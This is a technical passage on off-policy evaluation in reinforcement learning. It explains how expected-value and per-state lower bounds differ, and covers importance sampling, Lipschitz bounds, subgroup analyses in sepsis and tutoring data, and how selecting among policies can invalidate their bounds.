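An expected-value bound is a lower bound on J(π), a policy's average return over start states drawn from μ0. Off-policy evaluation, which uses data collected by one policy to estimate how well another would do, usually estimates this average. If the learned average is 70 and the bound holds, π will earn at least 70 on average over episodes that start from μ0. That may be enough for a company choosing between two advertising policies, since a few wasted advertisements do no harm if the average is good.

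### Bounding the average without a penalised Q-function

A penalised Q-function is only one way to get such a bound. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, work directly with the recorded returns. They multiply the return of each episode by a weight:

weight = Πₜ π(aₜ|sₜ)/π_b(aₜ|sₜ)

Importance sampling weights each episode's return by how much more or less likely π is to produce that episode than the behaviour policy π_b. The average weighted return equals J(π) in expectation if π_b has some chance of taking every action that π might take. A concentration inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from its expectation, then gives a lower bound on J(π). The method doesn't use Bellman backups, so it doesn't accumulate errors through bootstrapping.

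The lower bound also remains valid when π takes an action that π_b never takes. The data contain no episodes with that action, and because Thomas and colleagues rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1, the missing episodes can only lower the expected estimate. CQL's penalty for such an action, by contrast, is infinite.

Bounding J(π) is difficult because a few episodes can have enormous weights. Thomas and colleagues recorded 100,000 episodes of mountain car, a simulated task in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley. The weighted returns averaged 0.191 and the largest observed was about 316, but the largest possible exceeded a billion. Standard inequalities depend on the largest possible value, so Thomas and colleagues cap each weighted return at a threshold. Capping cannot raise the expected value, so a lower bound on the expected value after capping is also a lower bound on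 J(π). The threshold must not depend on the data used to compute the bound, so they choose it using a twentieth of the episodes and compute the bound from the rest.

| Inequality | Depends on | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Capped returns | the chosen threshold | 0.154 |
| Anderson | largest observed return | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | largest possible return and sample variance | −129,703 |
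| Chernoff–Hoeffding | largest possible return | −5,831,000 |

The true value lies between 0 and 1, so the last two bounds are useless.

Even the capped version needs a lot of data. In a simulator fitted to a large company's website, the existing advertising policy produced 0.0765 clicks per user over 20 advertisements and a new policy produced 0.086. It took 2 million recorded users to raise the 95% lower bound on the new policy to 0.077, just above the existing policy's rate. With 5 million, the bound was 0.0803.

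Long episodes make this worse. Suppose the behaviour policy picks between two actions at random and π always picks the same one. After 20 steps, only about one recorded episode in a million matches π throughout, and every other episode has weight zero. Jiang and Xie point out that this happens even in a problem with a single state, where a modest dataset should be enough.

Practitioners often accept approximate intervals instead, although a nominal 95% bound may then fail more than 5% of the time. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes strict intervals as usually too pessimistic and uses a normal approximation. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) combines resampling of the data with learned models of the environment. It cites earlier work in which resampling cut the data requirement by an order of magnitude.

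*Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) searches a class of Q-functions, without penalising them, for the highest and lowest starting values consistent with the data. The statistical condition has to hold only for the true Q-function of the one policy being evaluated. The lowest value bounds only the value at the start, as does the lowest plausible value in Bellman-consistent pessimism.

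### Bounds throughout the state space

Tang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration*, run a similar search with a different class and get a much stronger result. They assume that the true Q-function is Lipschitz, meaning that its value changes by at most η per unit of distance between state-action pairs. They also assume that rewards and transitions are deterministic. If qᵢ is a lower bound at the recorded pair xᵢ, then the value at any other pair x is at least qᵢ minus η times the distance. The best of these limits is

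Q_low(x) = maxᵢ [qᵢ − η d(x, xᵢ)]

A Bellman backup of Q_low at the recorded pairs gives new values of qᵢ, and the process repeats. If the starting values are low enough, each round raises the bound without passing the true value, so a user can stop after any round and still have a valid lower bound.

Q_low is a lower bound at every state-action pair, including those outside the dataset. Tang and colleagues minimise only the average over μ0, but that is enough here because one feasible function is lowest at every pair. If two η-Lipschitz functions satisfy the constraints on the data, their pointwise minimum is also η-Lipschitz and satisfies the same constraints. The linear class in the earlier two-state problem had no function that was lowest everywhere.

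Guaranteeing a small gap between the upper and lower bounds requires dense data. The gap is at most 2ηε/(1 − γ), where ε is the largest distance from any possible state-action pair to the nearest recorded one. With η = 2, γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, the gap is at most 8. In a six-dimensional space, halving ε takes roughly 64 times as much data, and a single unvisited region can keep ε large.

The user must also supply η, and data can rule out a value that is too small but can never confirm that one is large enough. Tang and colleagues start from an estimate and raise it by 10% at a time until it no longer contradicts the data. For a simulator of HIV treatment, they set γ to only 0.75 to keep η reasonable. With that γ, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 6% of its value.

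### How much an average can hide

Suppose a starting state has probability q and no other starting state is underestimated by more than U. The other states can then offset at most (1 − q)U in the average, so if the expected-value bound holds,

overestimate ≤ U(1 − q)/q

At q = 0.05 the limit is 19U. In the hospital example from the first section, 5% of patients arrived in shock, and the learned value for stable patients was 5 too low. The learned value for patients in shock could therefore be up to 95 too high. Their true value was 40, so a learned value of 135 would still have satisfied the bound. If greater pessimism made the learned value for stable patients 10 too low, the limit would rise to 190.

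The same inequality implies that at most a fraction U/(U + t) of episodes start in a state whose value is overestimated by t or more. With U = 5 and t = 50, that is about 9%. But an expected-value theorem doesn't supply U, so a user who wants either limit needs separate evidence that no starting state's value is underestimated by more than U.

### Uses that need more than the average

**New starting states.** Suppose the hospital starts receiving more emergencies, and the share of patients in shock rises from 5% to 25%. The original learned values of 75 and 90 then average 78.75, while the true average falls to 70. The expected-value bound fails once the share exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. A per-state bound would still hold under any change in the mix of recorded starting states, but it would not cover new kinds of patient.

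A policy may have to start mid-episode, as when a patient transfers from another hospital after two days of treatment or a robot resumes work after a power cut. These states often have no weight in μ0. If the user knows the distribution of restart states, the evaluation can use it as a new μ0. With importance sampling, this means cutting each recorded episode at the restart state and weighting only the remaining actions, which also makes the weights less extreme. The result is still an average over restarts, whereas a planner that compares the learned values of states it might reach a few steps ahead needs a bound on each value.

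**Decisions based on a state's value.** Suppose a system treats patients itself when V̂(s) is at least 60 and otherwise calls a doctor. Under a per-state bound, every patient it treats has a true value of at least 60. Under an expected-value bound, it could treat a patient in shock whose learned value is 90 but true value is 40. The states with the largest overestimates tend to pass such a threshold.

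The per-state bound must hold in all states at once for this to work. A separate 95% guarantee for each of 1,000 states would allow 50 failures on average. Excessive pessimism is also a problem, because the system would call a doctor for every stable patient if their learned value were 55. V(s) is the value of following π to the end, but the system may hand over to the doctor later. The bound still applies if the doctor does at least as well as π would from that point.

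A bound for a subgroup is an expected-value bound with μ0 restricted to that group's starting states. It is less demanding than a bound for every state, but it needs enough data from the group. A group with 5% of the episodes will typically have an interval about 4.5 times as wide as the whole population's, because width shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

### Subgroups of patients and students

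*Identification of Subgroups With Similar Benefits in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Keramati, Gottesman and colleagues, 2022) looks for groups that a new policy would help or harm. Its method grows a decision tree that splits patients by their initial state, then uses importance sampling to estimate the difference between the new and existing policies in each group. The splitting rule favours groups whose effects the data can estimate with confidence. In one test with 13-step episodes, a version that used the ordinary sample variance produced an average of 26 groups, compared with four for the full method.

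The first test of the method used 50,000 recorded episodes from a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The new policy used the ventilator more and blood-pressure drugs less than the existing one. It was better on average at every episode length but worse for diabetics, and the method identified this group. The true effects are known because the simulator can run both policies.

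Keramati and colleagues also used records of 14,971 intensive-care patients with sepsis. Their estimate for the new policy was 65.33, 2.43 higher than for the doctors' existing practice. Two of the five patient groups that the method found appeared likely to do worse under it. A second policy, which used blood-pressure drugs more often, appeared to harm three groups of sicker patients, and an intensive-care doctor found this plausible.

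The hospital results are much weaker evidence than the simulation. The effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted episodes that would be about as informative, was only 146.8 for the first policy, or 1% of the patients, even though Keramati and colleagues had built the policy to resemble existing practice. Noise affects both the choice of groups and the estimates within them, and it also makes the gain in the average uncertain.

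Gao, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested policies on real students in *Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design*. Their tutoring system for a university probability course decides whether a student solves each problem alone, gets hints or sees the solution. They used data from five semesters to choose among four policies for the 140 students in the sixth. One approach chose the policy with the best estimate for the whole population. Their own approach divided students into four groups by initial state and chose a policy for each group.

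In the two larger groups, which included 122 of the 140 students, their method did about as well as the best population-wide method. The results differed in the two smaller groups. The table shows the average learning gain, a normalised change in exam scores, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Group | Students in sixth semester | Policy chosen for the population | Policy chosen for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
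| Rushed between problems | 12 | −11.7 (−18.1 to −5.3) | 24.0 (10.2 to 37.7) |
| Overused hints | 6 | −19.9 (−72.1 to 32.4) | 31.7 (10.1 to 53.3) |

These groups are tiny, and the interval for the hint users under the population-wide choice runs from large losses to large gains. Some of the paper's intervals for earlier semesters do not contain their own averages. The method also adds synthetic data, so grouping may not explain the whole difference. In a sepsis simulation without synthetic data, grouping raised the average return from 0.123 to 0.149 with 5,000 recorded episodes, but only from 0.129 to 0.130 with 10,000.

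A lower bound on a group's average value, or on a single state's value, does not bound the return of an individual episode. A value of 80 could mean a return of 80 every time, or 100 for four patients in five and 0 for the fifth. *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) constructs intervals that should contain an episode's return with a chosen probability, minus an allowance for errors in the estimated weights. This probability is an average over starting states, so if 5% of patients are in shock, intervals with 95% coverage overall could miss the return for every one of them.

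### Choosing between policies

Lower bounds can be correct for every policy evaluated and still lead to choosing the wrong one. Suppose policy A is worth 10 and has a lower bound of 6, while policy B is worth 8 and has a lower bound of 7. Both bounds are correct, but choosing the policy with the higher bound selects B, which is worth 2 less than A. The bounds rank the policies in the wrong order because A's slack, the difference between its true value and its bound, is 4, while B's is 1.

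The loss from such a mistake cannot exceed the slack of the best policy. B is worth at least its own bound, which is at least as high as A's bound, so

J(B) ≥ L(B) ≥ L(A) = J(A) − slack(A)

where L is the lower bound. Making the bound tighter for good policies therefore matters more than making it tighter for bad ones. Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, developed a tighter bound for problems with a single decision. In their experiments, it also led to better choices than its main competitors.

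Ranking policies by CQL values at a fixed α favours those that stay close to the data, because their lower bounds are closer to their true values. Comparing training runs with different α is even riskier, because a smaller α can raise the learned value of the same policy.

*From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026) warns that choosing which patient groups to treat by estimated benefit alone can make decisions unstable, because a large apparent benefit in a small group may be noise. Ranking by lower bounds reduces this risk but favours large groups. A group of 100 with an estimated benefit of 10 and a margin of error of 8 has a lower bound of 2. A group of 10,000 with an estimated benefit of 4 and a margin of 0.8 has a lower bound of 3.2, so it ranks higher even though the smaller group may well benefit more.

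### Whether the bound survives the choice

A bound that holds for any one policy may fail for the policy that a learner selects using the same data. Suppose a learner has 100 policies, all worth 10, and picks the one with the highest lower bound. Each bound fails on 5% of datasets, independently of the others. At least one bound is then above 10 on 99.4% of datasets, so the selected policy's bound fails on 99.4% of datasets. In practice, the failures are usually correlated because the policies share data, so the rate would be lower, but the selection still favours bounds that are too high.

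The remedy is a uniform bound, which holds for all candidates at once:

Pr[ L(π) ≤ J(π) for every π in Π ] ≥ 1 − δ

To keep the total failure probability at most δ across K candidates, it is enough to give each candidate's bound a failure probability of δ/K. The margin in a typical concentration inequality grows with √log(K/δ), so at δ = 0.05 it becomes about 1.6 times as wide for 100 policies and 2.4 times as wide for a million. Neural networks can represent infinitely many policies, so the proof must instead use a measure of how varied they are. The condition in *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* would also have to hold for the true Q-function of every candidate.

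CQL's per-state theorem meets half of this requirement. Kumar and colleagues bound the total error in the estimated transition probabilities at each recorded state-action pair, and that bound holds for every policy at once. But the threshold for α depends on the policy, and no finite α meets it for every candidate if the behaviour policy is among them. A user would have to recheck the threshold for the policy that training produced.

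A simpler solution is to choose a policy on one part of the data and compute its bound on the held-out rest, where the policy counts as fixed. The drawback is that each part is smaller than the full dataset. *Subgroup Identification Using the personalized Package* (2018) explains the same need for separate data in medical statistics, where estimating a treatment's effect on the patients used to define the subgroups gives over-optimistic results. Keramati and colleagues also use separate samples for defining groups and estimating effects. If a developer tests ten policies on the same held-out data and keeps the best, each test must again use a tenth of the failure probability.

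*High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, applies the guarantee to the whole selection procedure. The user sets a minimum performance and a probability δ, and the algorithm returns a policy below that minimum with probability at most δ. The algorithm must sometimes return nothing, because the user may set a minimum that no policy can achieve. If every candidate is below the minimum, the algorithm may still return a policy in up to 5% of runs at δ = 0.05, and every policy it returns will be below the minimum.

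### The action with the highest learned value

A per-state bound applies to the average Q-value at a state over actions drawn from π. Many systems instead follow a different policy, taking the action with the highest learned Q-value.

In a simple example, a state has two actions, and both end the episode. The first is worth 0 and makes up 80% of the data, and the second is worth 10 and makes up 20%. The policy π picks each action half the time, so the state's true value under π is 5. With exact backups and α = 5.6, CQL's Equation 2 gives the first action a Q-value of 2.1 and the second 1.6. The learned state value is therefore 1.85, a valid lower bound on π's true value. But the first action has the higher Q-value, and taking it earns 0, which is less than 1.85.

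Evaluating the new policy, which always takes the first action, would reveal the problem. Its learned state value is −1.4, safely below 0. But the second action now gets a bonus because this policy never takes it, which raises that action's learned value to 15.6. This is the highest of any action and 5.6 too high, which can happen because each evaluation bounds only the value of the policy it evaluates.

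A pairwise bound covers the highest-valued action, but by itself it applies only to taking that action once and following π afterwards. It extends to a policy that takes the highest-valued action at every step if the penalty covers the backup error at every pair this policy can reach. Q̂ is then no higher than its own exact backup under π, and switching to the highest-valued action in the next state can only raise that backup. Repeating the argument step by step shows that Q̂ is also a lower bound for the new policy.
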